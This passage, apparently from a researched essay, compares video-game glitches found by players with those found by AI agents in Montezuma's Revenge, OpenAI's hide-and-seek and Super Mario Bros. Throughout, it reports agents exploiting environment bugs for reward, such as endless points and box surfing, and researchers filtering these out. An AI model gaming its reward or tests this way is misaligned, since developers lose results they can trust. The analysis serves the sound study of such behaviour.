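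A version of Go-Explore with some knowledge of the game was much less affected. It tracked which level it was on and favored cells on the highest level it had reached. In the 2021 formula, a cell's weight falls by a factor of ten for each level below the highest. This version could still trigger the bug, but none of its highest-scoring sequences used the curse, probably because it favored new levels.

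The researchers didn't want the bug to inflate their scores, so before the second phase they removed the sequences that used it. A game stuck in the treasure room can never reach the next level, so they discarded every sequence that ended on a lower level than the highest in that run's archive. They kept all 57 runs and took the best remaining sequence from each. The test would miss a sequence that got stuck in the treasure room of the highest level its run reached. That could have happened only in runs that got to the end of level two, and only one of the 100 runs finished that level.

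Without the filter, the networks would probably have learned the curse too. Sticky actions disrupt precise timing, but they don't affect an agent that is already holding the joystick to the right. The curse also earns points quickly. The best network from the version with game knowledge scored 18,003,200 points by finishing 1,441 levels in 28.7 hours, or about 174 points a second. A player under the curse would match that rate by picking up one gem every six seconds.

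It is unclear when players first documented the curse. The Compendium's entry is undated, as is the *Montezuma's Revenge* page on Atarimania, a site that catalogues Atari games. The Atarimania page describes the trick in nearly the same words and credits no one. One site probably copied the other, so the entries should not count as independent records. The earliest firm date is 2018, which Ecoffet et al. give for the Compendium list they cite.

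Go-Explore was announced in a blog post in November 2018, so someone could have added the Compendium's entry for the curse in response. This is unlikely, because the Compendium credits researchers when they find something. Its entry for the endless-points bug in Q*bert names the Freiburg group, while its entry for the curse names only Rodriguez. He very probably found the curse before the program did, at an unknown date in the 34 years between the cartridge's release and the blog post.

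Both players and agents could therefore trigger the bug, and the players' instructions are simple enough for anyone with the cartridge to follow. Neither the Compendium nor the Uber researchers explain why pushing against the wall stops Joe from falling.

### Dying to save time

When Joe dies in a room, he reappears where he entered it. The designers intended this, so it isn't a glitch, but players can exploit it to get back to the entrance without walking.

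Lobsterzelda's run, submitted in May 2019, reaches the third treasure room in 3 minutes and 0.55 seconds and includes five deliberate deaths. One comes straight after Joe picks up the key in the starting room, an idea Lobsterzelda credits to another player, Spikestuff. Another comes after Joe takes a key from a platform he can't climb back onto. He drops off a vine and dies to avoid the normal way out, which goes down, left and through two other rooms. Lobsterzelda also resets a room without dying. When a creature blocks the way, Joe climbs the ladder out of the room and comes straight back, which puts the creature on the other side.

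Savings like these matter more on the Atari 2600 than in the Commodore 64 and Sega Master System versions, where pressing up and down together at the end of a ladder lets Joe climb in mid-air and skip most of the game. Lobsterzelda notes that this doesn't work on the Atari 2600, so Joe has to go through the levels as intended.

The 2019 version of Go-Explore could not have discovered deliberate death, because the researchers ended each attempt as soon as Joe lost a life. They did this mainly for convenience, since the version with game knowledge tracked which room Joe was in by detecting sudden jumps in his position, and coming back to life at the entrance can look like a change of room. Ecoffet and colleagues also wrote that losing a life in Montezuma's Revenge is "a strict waste of time", because it returns the agent to a location it has already seen. They had noticed, however, that death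 could be useful in Pitfall, another Atari game, where a character who enters from the right and dies reappears on the left, past the hazards in between.

Dying doesn't help a program that can load any saved position, since it can already return to those positions directly. But a player has to walk, and one who dies in the starting room after taking the key returns to the entrance with the key, which is a different situation from having just arrived without it. Lobsterzelda's run used this death four months after the Uber researchers published their paper.

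Ecoffet and colleagues' later agent also learned to die on purpose. *First return, then explore* describes a "policy-based" version of Go-Explore in which a network learns to return to a chosen cell by following the best recorded route, rather than loading a saved position. The network earns a small reward for each cell it reaches along the route and a larger one at the end. Rewards that come sooner count for more, and when two routes to a cell have the same score, the archive keeps the shorter one. This gives the agent a reason to save time, much as a speedrunner does. It learned to sacrifice lives to get past hazards or to return to a room's entrance more quickly. The researchers attribute this to the lack of any penalty for losing a life.

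The players have the earlier published record, but the agent almost certainly didn't learn the trick from them. It trained on its own play, with no human games, and used some hand-written knowledge of the game, such as how to read Joe's position from the screen. The trick is also easy to find by accident, because everyone who plays dies often and sees Joe reappear at the entrance. A player then only has to notice that the entrance is sometimes where they want to be, and the agent only has to collect its next reward sooner after dying.

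The habit then led the agent into a real bug. In the ALE's version of Montezuma's Revenge, a player on the last life can't move on to the next level. The researchers say this doesn't happen in the original game. Because the agent used up lives so freely, it often reached the treasure room on its last life and got stuck there. They solved this by ending each attempt at the first death, which also removed the agent's reason for dying on purpose.

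Both bugs leave Joe stuck in the treasure room, but Go-Explore's curse in 2019 can't have been the last-life bug. The 2019 program ended every attempt at the first death, so Joe still had all his lives whenever he reached the treasure room.

### The key that comes back

The key in the starting room reappears some time after the player takes it. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, by Zakaria Mhammedi and James Cohan of Google Research, credits Salimans and Chen with documenting this in 2018. Mhammedi and Cohan consider it a feature rather than a bug, since some levels require the player to use that key several times.

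Some of Mhammedi and Cohan's best agents nevertheless use the key's return in a way the designers may not have intended. Instead of travelling to distant rooms for the other keys, an agent moves back and forth between the starting room and the one next to it until the key returns. This sometimes finishes a level faster than crossing it would, and they attribute their highest scores partly to this.

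Lobsterzelda did not use the returning key. The notes describe choosing two of the three keys elsewhere in the level and testing many routes, especially in level two. Waiting for the key to return may be too slow for a run that finishes each level in about a minute. The agents were trained to maximise their score and their routes were probably slower, so waiting could save them time even if it would slow down a near-perfect run.

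### The middle-room bug

Mhammedi and Cohan's paper, which first appeared in March 2026, also reports a new bug. Their program explores by search, as Go-Explore does, but it keeps a population of games in progress instead of an archive of cells. The Atari experiments use 128 copies of the game, in four groups of 32. Each copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 3 to 20 steps. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a clone of its group's leader. The leader is the copy with the highest score, with ties going to the copy whose screen is least familiar. The program measures familiarity with a network that makes smaller prediction errors on images it has seen often. At intervals, all the copies in a group jump to their leader's position, and a group that has fallen behind the best overall score jumps to the overall leader's position.

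The bug occurs in the middle room of each level, which contains a torch and a rolling skull. It works as follows:

1. Joe carries a key into the room and gets onto the rope on the right-hand side.
2. He jumps to the left, towards the platform where the skull rolls back and forth.
3. When he touches the platform, he loses the key and the player receives points.

Doing the jump once is a poor trade, because Joe loses a key he needs. But the designers made the key in the starting room reappear, so the player can fetch it and repeat the jump for unlimited points.

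Mhammedi and Cohan do not give a cause. The program may treat the platform as a locked door, since opening a door also uses up a key. Someone could test this guess by comparing the points for touching the platform with the points for opening a door, and then checking how the cartridge's code detects doors.

The bug was a serious problem for this search method. The program ranks copies by score first and uses unfamiliarity only to break ties. Once one copy finds an endless source of points, it becomes the leader, the others are soon playing from its position, and the whole population stays on the same level. Go-Explore is less vulnerable because it can still choose cells it archived earlier. Even in runs where the curse produced the top score, the Uber researchers could find another sequence that had left the treasure room.

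To block the bug, Mhammedi and Cohan added a check that runs whenever a copy earns points. It has two parts:

- **Is Joe in the middle room?** The program compares a patch of the screen, 20 by 20 pixels, with stored pictures of the same patch from different levels.
- **Has he just jumped off the rope?** The program looks at the last four frames and measures how much the area around the rope has changed from one to the next.

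If both answers were yes, the program treated that copy as dead and replaced it with a clone of the leader. This check applied only during exploration. In the second phase, the networks trained on the game's ordinary rewards, starting from recordings that did not use the bug.

### Had players seen it?

Mhammedi and Cohan call the bug "previously undocumented". Neither the Atari Compendium's page on the game nor Lobsterzelda's detailed notes on the route mentions losing a key on the skull's platform. The Compendium page has three entries, which describe the treasure room curse, say that a player can finish the game without the torch, and say that one screen has an exit nobody can reach. A player, Luc Pycke, investigated that exit by modifying the program in the Stella emulator to put Joe on the other side of the screen, and found an invisible wall.

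The closest match is a player's comment on Atarimania, which describes Joe entering the room to get the torch, getting stuck at the top of the screen and refusing to move. This is probably the same room, since Mhammedi and Cohan's middle room contains the torch. But in the comment Joe gets stuck as soon as he enters, whereas in the 2026 bug he has to reach the rope and jump, and he can then carry on playing and repeat the trick. The comment also doesn't mention a key, the rope or any points, so it isn't an earlier report of this bug.

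These records are consistent with Mhammedi and Cohan's claim, but they cover only a few pages on three websites.

Players may well have triggered the bug without writing about it. Jumping off a rope while holding a key is ordinary play, unlike pausing for a split second after a level ends in Q*bert. A player who triggered the bug would lose a key and gain some points, but might not connect either with the platform, especially while trying to avoid the rolling skull.

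Players who noticed the bug would have had little reason to write it down or develop it further. For a speedrunner, losing a key is a setback. For someone chasing a high score, the treasure room curse is more convenient, since the gems keep appearing in one room and the player doesn't have to go back to the start and wait for a key. The lack of a record is therefore weaker evidence that players never found this bug than it would be for a bug that saved time or offered the only endless source of points. The search program recorded every increase in score, however inconvenient, and this one was available long before the treasure room.

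It is also possible that the middle-room bug does not occur on the original console. Mhammedi and Cohan found it in the emulated game, and the ALE's version of Montezuma's Revenge has a last-life bug that the Uber researchers say is absent from the original. But the middle-room bug may come from the cartridge, like the endless-points bug in Q*bert, which experienced players first blamed on the emulator. Anyone with a working console could test this by carrying a key to the rope, jumping left onto the skull's platform and seeing whether the key is still there.

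## Hide-and-seek: box surfing and other physics exploits

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the seekers, agents trained by researchers at the AI company OpenAI, learned to stand on a box and ride it across the floor. The researchers called this box surfing, and it depends on a gap in the simulated physics. They had built the game themselves and no outsider had played it, so human players had no chance to find the trick first. But people had found a similar error in a commercial game, Half-Life 2, more than a decade earlier.

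### The game and the training

One to three hiders play against one to three seekers in an area with three to nine movable boxes, two movable ramps, and randomly placed walls and rooms. A game lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to run away or rearrange the objects. Nobody earns any reward during this period. On each later step, the hiders get one point if the seekers can see none of them and lose one if a seeker can see any of them. The seekers get the opposite. Nobody earns anything for touching a box or a ramp.

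Each agent is a simulated sphere that can do three things at once on every step:

- **Move.** The agent applies a force to itself along the floor and can also turn.
- **Grab.** The agent binds itself to the nearest object for as long as it keeps the grab action switched on.
- **Lock.** The agent fixes an object in place, and only its own team can unlock it.

An agent can grab or lock only objects that are close to it and in front of it.

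The agents learn by reinforcement learning and self-play. They play against copies of themselves, so their opponents improve as fast as they do. In most of the experiments, a single network controls both hiders and seekers, and its input indicates which side it is playing. When one team finds a strategy that works, the other team's old behaviour stops earning reward, and training reinforces any variation that beats the new strategy.

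### Six strategies

Baker and colleagues found that the agents went through six stages, in this order:

1. **Running and chasing.** The hiders run away and the seekers follow them.
2. **Shelters.** After about 25 million games, the hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them and hide inside.
3. **Ramps.** After another 75 million games, the seekers drag a ramp to the shelter and use it to jump in.
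4. **Ramp defence.** After 10 million more, the hiders use the preparation time to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.
5. **Box surfing.** After 380 million games in total, the seekers drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, ride it to the shelter and jump in.
6. **Surf defence.** The hiders lock every box before they build their shelter.

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last. According to Quanta Magazine, they had predicted that the agents would hide, chase and build forts, but not that a seeker would move a box while standing on it. In OpenAI's announcement, the team wrote that the agents used some strategies "we did not know our environment supported".

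Most of the training took place between the fourth and fifth stages. The ramp defence appeared after about 110 million games by the counts above, or 132 million by the figure Baker and colleagues give elsewhere for their default settings, so the seekers needed roughly 250 to 270 million more games to start surfing. They could still climb a locked ramp but could no longer move it to the shelter. They had to bring a box to the ramp instead, get on top, keep hold of the box and push in the right direction. They gained nothing from these steps until a hider came into view. An agent faces the same problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where treasure lies beyond several dangerous rooms. Unlike that game, hide-and-seek changed as the agents learned, because the hiders kept altering what the seekers had to overcome.

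The variety of the training games also mattered. Baker and colleagues repeated the training with less randomness. All six stages still appeared with one hider against one seeker and a fixed set of seven boxes, as long as the walls and starting positions varied. Without walls, the agents reached four stages with mixed team sizes and only two with one agent a side. In a simpler version with one fixed room and a ramp that the agents could not lock, the hiders pulled the ramp into the room and blocked the doors with boxes. That version also stopped at four stages, presumably because the seekers no longer had a way to climb onto a box.

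Several differently configured runs learned surfing separately, so agents found it much more reliably than the endless-points bug in Q*bert, which only one of six full runs learned to exploit. But training took a lot of computing power, with 380 million games of 240 steps each, or about 91 billion steps. When the researchers trained on smaller batches of experience, the agents never even reached the ramp defence.

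Locking the boxes only partly protected the hiders from surfing, and their average reward kept falling after they learned to do it. Baker and colleagues suggest that one or two hiders often don't have time to lock every box. Teams of two locked 25 per cent more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36 per cent more.

### Why a box can carry its rider

Baker and colleagues explain that agents can surf because the movement action applies a force to them whether or not they are touching the ground. If an agent is also holding the box beneath it, the box moves along with it.

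When a person walks on a real floor, their feet push backwards on the floor, and the floor pushes them forwards with equal force. The simulation leaves out the feet and just adds the forward force to the agent. This gives the right result as long as the agent is on the floor, because the floor wouldn't have moved anyway.

The missing backward push matters when the agent stands on a box. If a real person tries to move a box by walking on top of it, their feet push the box backwards with a force F and the box pushes them forwards with F. The two forces cancel, so walking gives the person and the box together no net push. In the simulation, F is an external force on the agent, opposed only by the friction f between the box and the floor. The grip rigidly holds the box at the same distance and angle from the agent, so the two move as one body with acceleration (F − f)/(m + M), where m is the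 agent's mass and M is the box's. If F is greater than f, the box slides. Without the grip, the force would mostly carry the agent off the edge.

A surfing seeker moves a box with the same force and grip that hiders had used to drag boxes across the floor since the second stage, but it does so while standing on the box. The rule that an agent can grab only what is in front of it evidently doesn't exclude a box underneath it.

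The error is in the rules for movement and grabbing that the researchers added to the physics engine, MuJoCo. The engine itself correctly calculated how a body would move under a force that had no source. The researchers could have fixed the error by applying an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent was standing on, or by making an agent let go of any object beneath it. Baker and colleagues do not report doing either, and they counted surfing and the defence against it among the six stages.

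### Running away and misusing ramps

OpenAI's announcement ended with a set of videos of surprising behaviour. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported what three of them showed besides surfing:

- In rare cases, hiders learned to take a box and run away with it endlessly.
- Hiders used the way the simulation handles contact between objects to remove ramps from the play area.
- Seekers learned that they could launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

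The hiders ran endlessly because a hider far away behind a box is well hidden, and nothing in the original reward made it stay. To stop this, Baker and colleagues changed the reward so that agents lose 10 points if they go too far outside a square with sides of 18 metres. The penalty presumably applies on every step spent outside, since a hider can earn up to 144 points in a game by staying hidden and a single deduction of 10 would hardly discourage it from leaving.

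The two ramp tricks probably involve errors in the physics engine's calculations. An engine of this kind moves everything forward in short steps, so two objects can overlap slightly before the program pushes them apart. An object wedged against a wall at an awkward angle can then be pushed much harder than it would be in reality. This is a guess, since neither the paper nor the reports of the videos explain the cause. Baker and colleagues describe no repair to the contact calculations, but in the simpler version with one fixed room, agents lose reward for leaving the play area or taking an object out of it, which would discourage hiders from throwing the ramp away.

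Changing the reward does not always get rid of a behaviour. Baker and colleagues also tried a game in which seekers collect food and hiders try to stop them. They hoped the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation time, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and trap them there with boxes. The trap appeared after about 70 billion samples of play. The researchers had already penalised hiders for going near the walls after the preparation time, to keep them close to the food. When they removed this penalty, the trap appeared after 35 billion samples, and one hider stayed inside with the seekers. When they extended the penalty to the whole game, the trap took 140 billion samples to appear, and the hiders learned to stay near the middle and push the seekers with a long box.

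That strategy is an exploit, but it doesn't rely on a glitch. Pushing and blocking work in the simulation much as they do in the real world, and a careful reader of the rules could have foreseen that seekers who can't move are easy to lock up.

### Prop flying in Half-Life 2

In the first-person shooter Half-Life 2, players can pick up and carry many objects, known as props. Speedrunners use a trick called prop flying, in which they ride a prop while holding it. According to SourceRuns, a community that speedruns games built on Valve's Source engine, if a player picks up a prop while standing on it and then jumps, the prop follows them up. The player can then land on it and jump again to gain more height. Flat props with plenty of standing room work best, and holding the forward key usually stops the prop from slipping away.

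SourceRuns' *Flying*, an older page on the community's wiki, credits the discovery to the player DemonStrate, who first described it on the HL2World forum. In the forum thread *Blast from the past*, DemonStrate recalls sending two recordings and a written explanation to the team behind Half-Life 2 Done Quick, a collaborative speedrun. As far as he knows, the team wasn't flying before that. The finished run was the first to show the trick, with a player flying on a can of paint in an early level.

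Neither page dates the discovery. The game was released on 16 November 2004, according to SourceRuns' *Category:Half-Life 2*, and the team finished the run on 8 March 2006, according to SourceRuns' *Half-Life 2 Done Quick*. So DemonStrate found prop flying within those sixteen months, at least thirteen years before OpenAI published its agents.

Players then developed it well beyond the original jump. *Tricks Text*, a forum thread about the team's guide to its tricks, lists climbing, sailing and hovering as separate forms of flying. To climb, the player holds an object slanted in front of them, so that they keep jumping into it, land sooner and rise faster. Players use sailing to come down.

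Prop flying stopped working in its original form when the game moved to a newer version of the engine, a change that Kotaku's *Finishing Half-Life 2 In 40 Minutes* dates to 2010. In that version, the game tends to drop the object automatically or shift it so that the player can't land on it. Players of Half-Life 2: Episode One had already found a way to fly in the newer engine. They ride a barrel or a supply crate and grab it again after every jump, although they can't stop mid-flight without falling. Other speedrunners avoid the problem by playing an old version of the game.

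Players of Garry's Mod, a sandbox game built on the same engine, can also pick up objects and ride them, a trick that some call prop surfing. It is much less well documented than prop flying. The name is confusing because surfing in Source games usually means sliding along steep slopes to gain speed, which some servers for Garry's Mod and Counter-Strike: Source run as a separate game mode, according to the Valve Developer Community, a wiki for people who make Source games.

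### How similar the two tricks are

In both tricks, the rider controls the movement of an object that is holding them up. This would not work in reality, because anyone who pulls up on the board they are standing on also pushes down on it with their feet. Each game applies a force that moves the rider or the object but leaves out at least part of the opposite force that would cancel it.

In hide-and-seek, the push comes from the movement force, which needs no footing, but in Half-Life 2 it comes from the way the game carries objects. SourceRuns' *Prop Boosting* describes a related trick in which a player jumps over an object, grabs it, and looks up before it reaches their hands. The object ends up behind the player and pushes them forward as it moves back towards its place in front of them. The game apparently keeps moving a held object towards a point that moves with the player. When a player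 standing on the object jumps, that point rises with them, the object follows, and the game treats it as solid ground for the next jump. This account of the cause is an inference, because SourceRuns describes what players do and see, not the game's code.

A surfing agent needs a ramp to get onto its box, then stays on it and slides along the floor. It can't gain height, because its movement force acts only along the floor. A flying player repeatedly jumps off the object and can go up as well as across. Neither technique would work in the other game without changes, and the agents can't jump except by running up a ramp.

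The agents and the players almost certainly found their tricks independently, since the agents learned only from playing one another and had no access to forums or recordings. The glitches are not the same, because the two games have different code and physics engines, but both come from a mistake that game makers can easily repeat. The rules for moving and for holding objects each work well until a player stands on the object they are holding. An experienced Half-Life 2 speedrunner who tried the hide-and-seek game would quite likely have tested standing on a held object early on, just as glitch hunters on the Atari and the Game Boy try what worked in other games.

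### Glitch or fair play?

The agents broke no rule, so it is hard to defend calling their behaviour cheating, as Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* did. The reward included nothing about staying on the floor, and the agents had no other information about how people are supposed to play. The hiders could also defend themselves by locking the boxes, so surfing didn't ruin the game the way endless points ruined the scores in Q*bert.

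Whether surfing is a glitch depends on what the makers intended and whether their code or physics contains an error or gap. The researchers clearly didn't intend it. One can argue that it isn't an error, because the program did exactly what they had written and a simulated world need not obey real physics. An agent that can push itself along in mid-air is no stranger than the many game characters who can change direction during a jump.

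Baker and colleagues at OpenAI presented the game as physically grounded and hoped that it would produce skills relevant to people, so a box that an agent can move while standing on it is a failure by their own standard. They seem to agree. They list surfing, together with running away behind boxes, among the "small inaccuracies" in the environment's design that agents exploited, and they call for methods of generating environments without these unwanted behaviours. Surfing therefore counts as a glitch, even though the same paper presents it as one of its six stages of emergent strategy.

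Speedrunners disagree about prop flying in much the same way. SourceRuns calls it a glitch. The team behind Half-Life 2 Done Quick insisted in its notes that flying is "a technique, a skill", and not a glitch on a par with noclip, a cheat command that lets a player pass through walls. Their point was that flying takes practice and happens inside the game as Valve released it. In 2014, a member of the community, supported by most of the others, accused the run of cheating because many of one player's segments had used a protected command that changes the speed of the game, not because of flying.

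The distinction matters to OpenAI for a practical reason. An agent that had learned to build shelters could, in principle, use the same idea with real boxes, but box surfing would not work outside the simulation.

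## Super Mario Bros.: what players found after forty years, and what programs found

Players and programs have both searched for glitches in Super Mario Bros., which Nintendo released in 1985. By 2013, a program was exploiting a small bug in the game. In 2026, a group of players achieved arbitrary code execution, making the console run instructions of their choosing. They got the idea from a crash in the game's sequel that a casual player had posted online a year earlier.

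### A crash in The Lost Levels

The sequel came out in Japan in 1986 as Super Mario Bros. 2 and is known elsewhere as The Lost Levels. According to GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game*, a player called LuigiSidekick posted clips of it on Twitter on 13 March 2025. In one, Mario falls into lava in the final level, 8-4, while touching a castle wall, and the game crashes. LuigiSidekick was playing an emulated version on the Nintendo Switch.

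*Mario's Next ACE*, an article in the speedrunning newsletter The Gold Split, adds that LuigiSidekick had no connection with speedrunning and that the clip took weeks to attract attention. On 28 March, a TAS author called Simplistic6502 found it on a chat server for people who study the console. He reproduced the crash in an emulator and looked for the cause in the game's code.

The game tracks enemies and similar objects in six slots, and a zero marks a slot as free. Most enemies need one slot, but Bowser and the long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs, need two. When one of them loads, the game searches the list for another zero but doesn't stop at the end. If all the slots are full, it continues into the neighbouring memory and overwrites the first zero it finds.

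In the notes to the first tool-assisted run that used the glitch, alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues (2025), in *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818*, explain how this leads to code execution:

1. A long firebar loads while the slots are full. The stray number lands in a byte that the game doesn't use, so nothing happens.
2. Another long firebar loads. The unused byte is no longer zero, so the game looks further, into the list of enemy types. The green Koopa Troopa, a turtle, is type 0. The game mistakes that zero for a free slot and changes the turtle to type 132, or $84 in the base-16 notation that programmers use.
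3. No enemy of type 132 exists. The game finds each enemy's routine by looking up its type in a table of addresses, and this lookup falls beyond the end of the table. The bytes there happen to form the address $0747, which is in the console's working memory.
4. The processor runs whatever numbers it finds at that address as instructions. Three bytes further on, the game stores the buttons pressed on the two controllers.

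In ordinary play the numbers there make no sense as instructions, and the game is likely to crash. To prevent this, the tool-assisted run holds B and Select on the second controller, which together make the number for "return to the normal program". Then Mario takes damage, which changes the number at $0747 and sends the processor on to the first controller's buttons. The two controllers' buttons now form an instruction to jump to an address made from the horizontal positions of two of Mario's fireballs. With the fireballs in the right places, the processor jumps to the code that runs when Mario touches the axe at the end of the last castle, and the ending starts.

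LuigiSidekick crashed the game by accident and could neither repeat nor explain it. "How the hell did I do that?" he wrote on Twitter after seeing what others had done with the crash. Other people may well have crashed the game this way during the previous 39 years, since it takes only a crowded screen in the last level. As The Gold Split points out, games crash all the time for many reasons, and most people would have ignored this crash. People worked out the later steps mainly by reading the code, and Alexyweb submitted the run on 1 April 2025, only four days after Simplistic6502 reproduced the crash.

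In *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668*, HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026) then removed nine frames by tightening the route through the last room. Their run is 19.25 seconds faster than the best tool-assisted run without the glitch. Three players, including the record holder Niftski, devised a set-up that lets people perform the glitch by hand, and Niftski used it in a full run that beat his previous record by more than 12 seconds.

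The glitch also works in All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros., a version made in 1986 to promote a Japanese radio programme. 8BitPlumber, KingKappa and colleagues used it to finish that game in December 2025 (*FDS All Night Nippon Super Mario Bros. "game end glitch" in 05:09.690*). They explain on TASVideos that the game's last level comes almost directly from The Lost Levels.

### Why the original game looked safe

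The original Super Mario Bros. contains the same error. In April 2025, alexyweb and colleagues concluded that none of its levels could produce the impossible enemy. They thought that even if one could, the cartridge version would probably crash, because a stray zero among the instructions sends the processor into an endless loop.

*Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ*, an undated page that the glitch hunter -7 wrote before the discovery, treated code execution as an open question. The game is smaller than most for its console and players have a complete disassembly of it, but -7 pointed out that they were still finding new bugs. The best lead at the time, which nobody had made work, started from a "glitched world", one of 248 worlds that Nintendo never designed. In one of them, killing Bowser with fireballs turns him into an enemy that doesn't exist, and the processor eventually jumps to the address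 $2060. But players can reach these worlds only if the memory holds particular values when the console is switched on. That takes luck or swapping cartridges while the console is running, and speedrunning rules may not allow either.

Threecreepio, who had helped build the Lost Levels run, began looking at the original Super Mario Bros. in late March 2025. He was confident that code execution was impossible and thought it was a good time to check.

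He chose the version for the Famicom Disk System, a Japanese add-on that loads games from disks, partly because the stray zeros don't crash it. The disk version also has a much more useful Minus World, a level that players reach through a well-known glitch. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) explains that the glitch leaves the number 36 where the game stores the current world. The game has no character for 36, so "36-1" appears as "-1", and the game builds the level from data that was never meant to describe one. In the disk version, some of that data is the game's own program, which the game reads as a very long list of enemies, including many Bowsers.

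### How the 2026 run works

The finished run, which the team published in 2026, goes through these steps:

1. **Finish the game once.** This unlocks the second quest, a harder version in which armoured Buzzy Beetles replace the Goombas. The quickest way is through the Minus World.
2. **Go back to the Minus World as Luigi**, the second player's character, and continue past the flagpole.
3. **Fill the slots.** One Buzzy Beetle appears high in the air, and Buzzy Beetles turn to face the player when they land. If Luigi is on the right of the screen, the beetle walks right, towards Bowser, and takes up a slot that would otherwise be free.
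4. **Load a Bowser with one slot left.** Bowser needs two, so the game runs off the end of the list and fills two unused bytes.
5. **Load another Bowser in the same way.** There is no green Koopa in the list of enemy types, so the first zero lies just beyond it, in the byte that records what the player is doing. Zero means standing on the ground. The game changes it to $84.
6. **Let the game look up what a player in state $84 should do.** The lookup runs off the end of another table, and the processor jumps to $2060, the same address as in -7's lead.
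7. **Change the program.** That address belongs to the graphics chip. What the processor reads there depends on the height of a Blooper, a squid that the player has steered into position. The processor treats this number as an instruction, and the instruction overwrites one byte of the game's program.
8. **Reset the console and start in world 3-1.** The altered byte is in the routine that moves power-ups. Once a mushroom has finished rising from its block, the routine sends the processor into the working memory, just before the controller inputs.
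9. **Enter the instructions.** Twelve frames of input, with one instruction on each, set the world number to 8 and tell the game that the player has finished the castle.

This way of changing the program works only on the disk version, which copies the game from the disk into 32 kilobytes of writable memory. A cartridge keeps its program on a chip that the console can't alter. OnehundredthCoin, another member of the team, had earlier achieved code execution on the cartridge version, but only by swapping cartridges, which TASVideos normally bans.

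The press reports differ from the authors' notes on one point, the sequence of crashes and resets. HotHardware's *New Super Mario Bros Ace Trick Discovered After 40 Years* describes two crashes with a reset after each. In the notes, the game runs off the end of its list twice during one visit to the Minus World, and the player then resets once.

### Accident, trial and reasoning

For the original game, nobody had a crash to start from. Threecreepio knew about the error and looked for a place where it could do something useful. He modified the game to make the Minus World's data easier to look through, and from April to October 2025 he tried every combination of enemies he could get to appear, but none worked. The level is underwater, where Mario can't stomp on enemies and they don't turn round when they collide. The later Bowsers were too far away to reach in time.

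On Christmas Day 2025, Threecreepio set up a group chat with Simplistic6502, Lain and Kosmic, a former holder of the Super Mario Bros. record. He and Kosmic went over the reasons why it couldn't work, one of which was that a single Goomba walked the wrong way. Threecreepio remembered that Goombas become Buzzy Beetles in the second quest. He had presumably known both facts about the beetles for years, but had been testing only the first quest. He reached this step by reasoning, although he had learned from months of failed trials exactly which enemy he needed to turn round.

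Simplistic6502 worked out from the code that $84 in the player's state would lead to the graphics chip. Neither he nor threecreepio thought they could do anything with it. OnehundredthCoin joined because he happened to hear Kosmic say on a livestream that code execution was extremely close but not possible. He had recently been writing tests for emulator developers, including one for exactly what the processor reads from this part of the graphics chip. He recognised that the processor would read the same number three times in a row, and that this number would be the height of the last object on the screen's list.

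There are only 256 possible heights, so OnehundredthCoin had an emulator try them all. About 20 produced instructions that wrote to useful places. Threecreepio checked each one against the disassembly and found one that broke the code that scrolls the screen and sent the processor to within 20 bytes of the controller inputs, but he couldn't get it any further. Then Simplistic6502 noticed that one of the instructions used a number that is 0 for Mario and 1 for Luigi, so playing as Luigi would shift the write by one byte. That gave them a new list of bytes to check, and one of them was in the power-up routine.

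The last part was luck. The altered routine leaves an extra byte on the stack, the list of addresses that tells the processor where to return after each routine. That byte and the one already there form an address 22 bytes before the controller inputs, and the team could control what lay in between. Within 15 minutes of trying it, threecreepio had code execution that he could control easily. Still, the team found the address only because they were already checking where each possible change sent the processor.

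Simplistic6502 then planned the quickest way to the ending, mostly by reasoning. World 1-1 has a mushroom close to the start, but its mountain backdrop makes the processor read a number that freezes it. World 3-1 has a different backdrop. HappyLee later saved two frames by adjusting where Mario and a kicked turtle shell would be when the instructions ran.

The press gave most of the credit to Kosmic, who explained the discovery in a video. Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* describes him as assembling a research team. But threecreepio says that the work began nine months before the team formed, and that Kosmic contributed by keeping the discussion going, bringing in Simplistic6502 and running the result on a real console.

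### What the glitch costs, and how often it works

The glitch doesn't help anyone finish Super Mario Bros. faster. HotHardware gave the shortest route using it as 5 minutes 15 seconds, about 30 seconds behind the record, but the gap seems to have been closer to 20 seconds. Walker (2026), in *Super Mario Bros. Speedrunners Are 0.1 Seconds Away From Perfection*, reports that LeKukie set the current record of 4:54.365 on 2 June 2026, and the previous record was at most a second or two slower. The times may follow different rules, since tool-assisted runs are timed from the moment the console starts.

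Kosmic told Polygon that the value of the glitch is in having solved the problem and being able to reach any world or level without cheats. Threecreepio has also built tools that he says could load an entirely different game through the controllers.

The run is also unreliable on real hardware. Each time the console is switched on, the clocks of its processor and graphics chip line up in one of four ways, more or less at random. In one of the four, the processor reads the wrong number from the graphics chip. That would give a success rate of three in four, but OnehundredthCoin lists several other sources of variation, some of which differ between individual consoles. Kosmic got the run to work on his console at least three times. Consoles with older graphics chips can't run it at all, because the processor can't read the relevant number from those chips.

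Most of the glitches described so far were noticed first and explained later, if at all. The team could explain this one before anyone had seen it, though they still can't repeat it every time. A player is very unlikely to have met it by chance, because they would have had to finish the disk version, return to the Minus World as Luigi, and get past the flagpole with the right enemies on screen and a Blooper at the right height. They would then have seen only a crash.

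LeKukie's record is six frames slower than a theoretically perfect run. Players had spent decades refining that route and had closely studied the tricks that might shorten it, but they had much less reason to study the far end of the Minus World on the second quest. Under the submission, one TASVideos member listed "SMB1 is too well studied to have ACE [arbitrary code execution] hiding in it" as a falsehood that speedrunners believe.

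### learnfun and playfun

In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy published two programs that play Nintendo Entertainment System games with no built-in knowledge of any particular game. Learnfun works out a goal from a recording of a person playing, and playfun then searches for inputs that make progress toward it. Murphy presented them in the proceedings of SIGBOVIK, a conference for joke papers, but said the work was "100% real".

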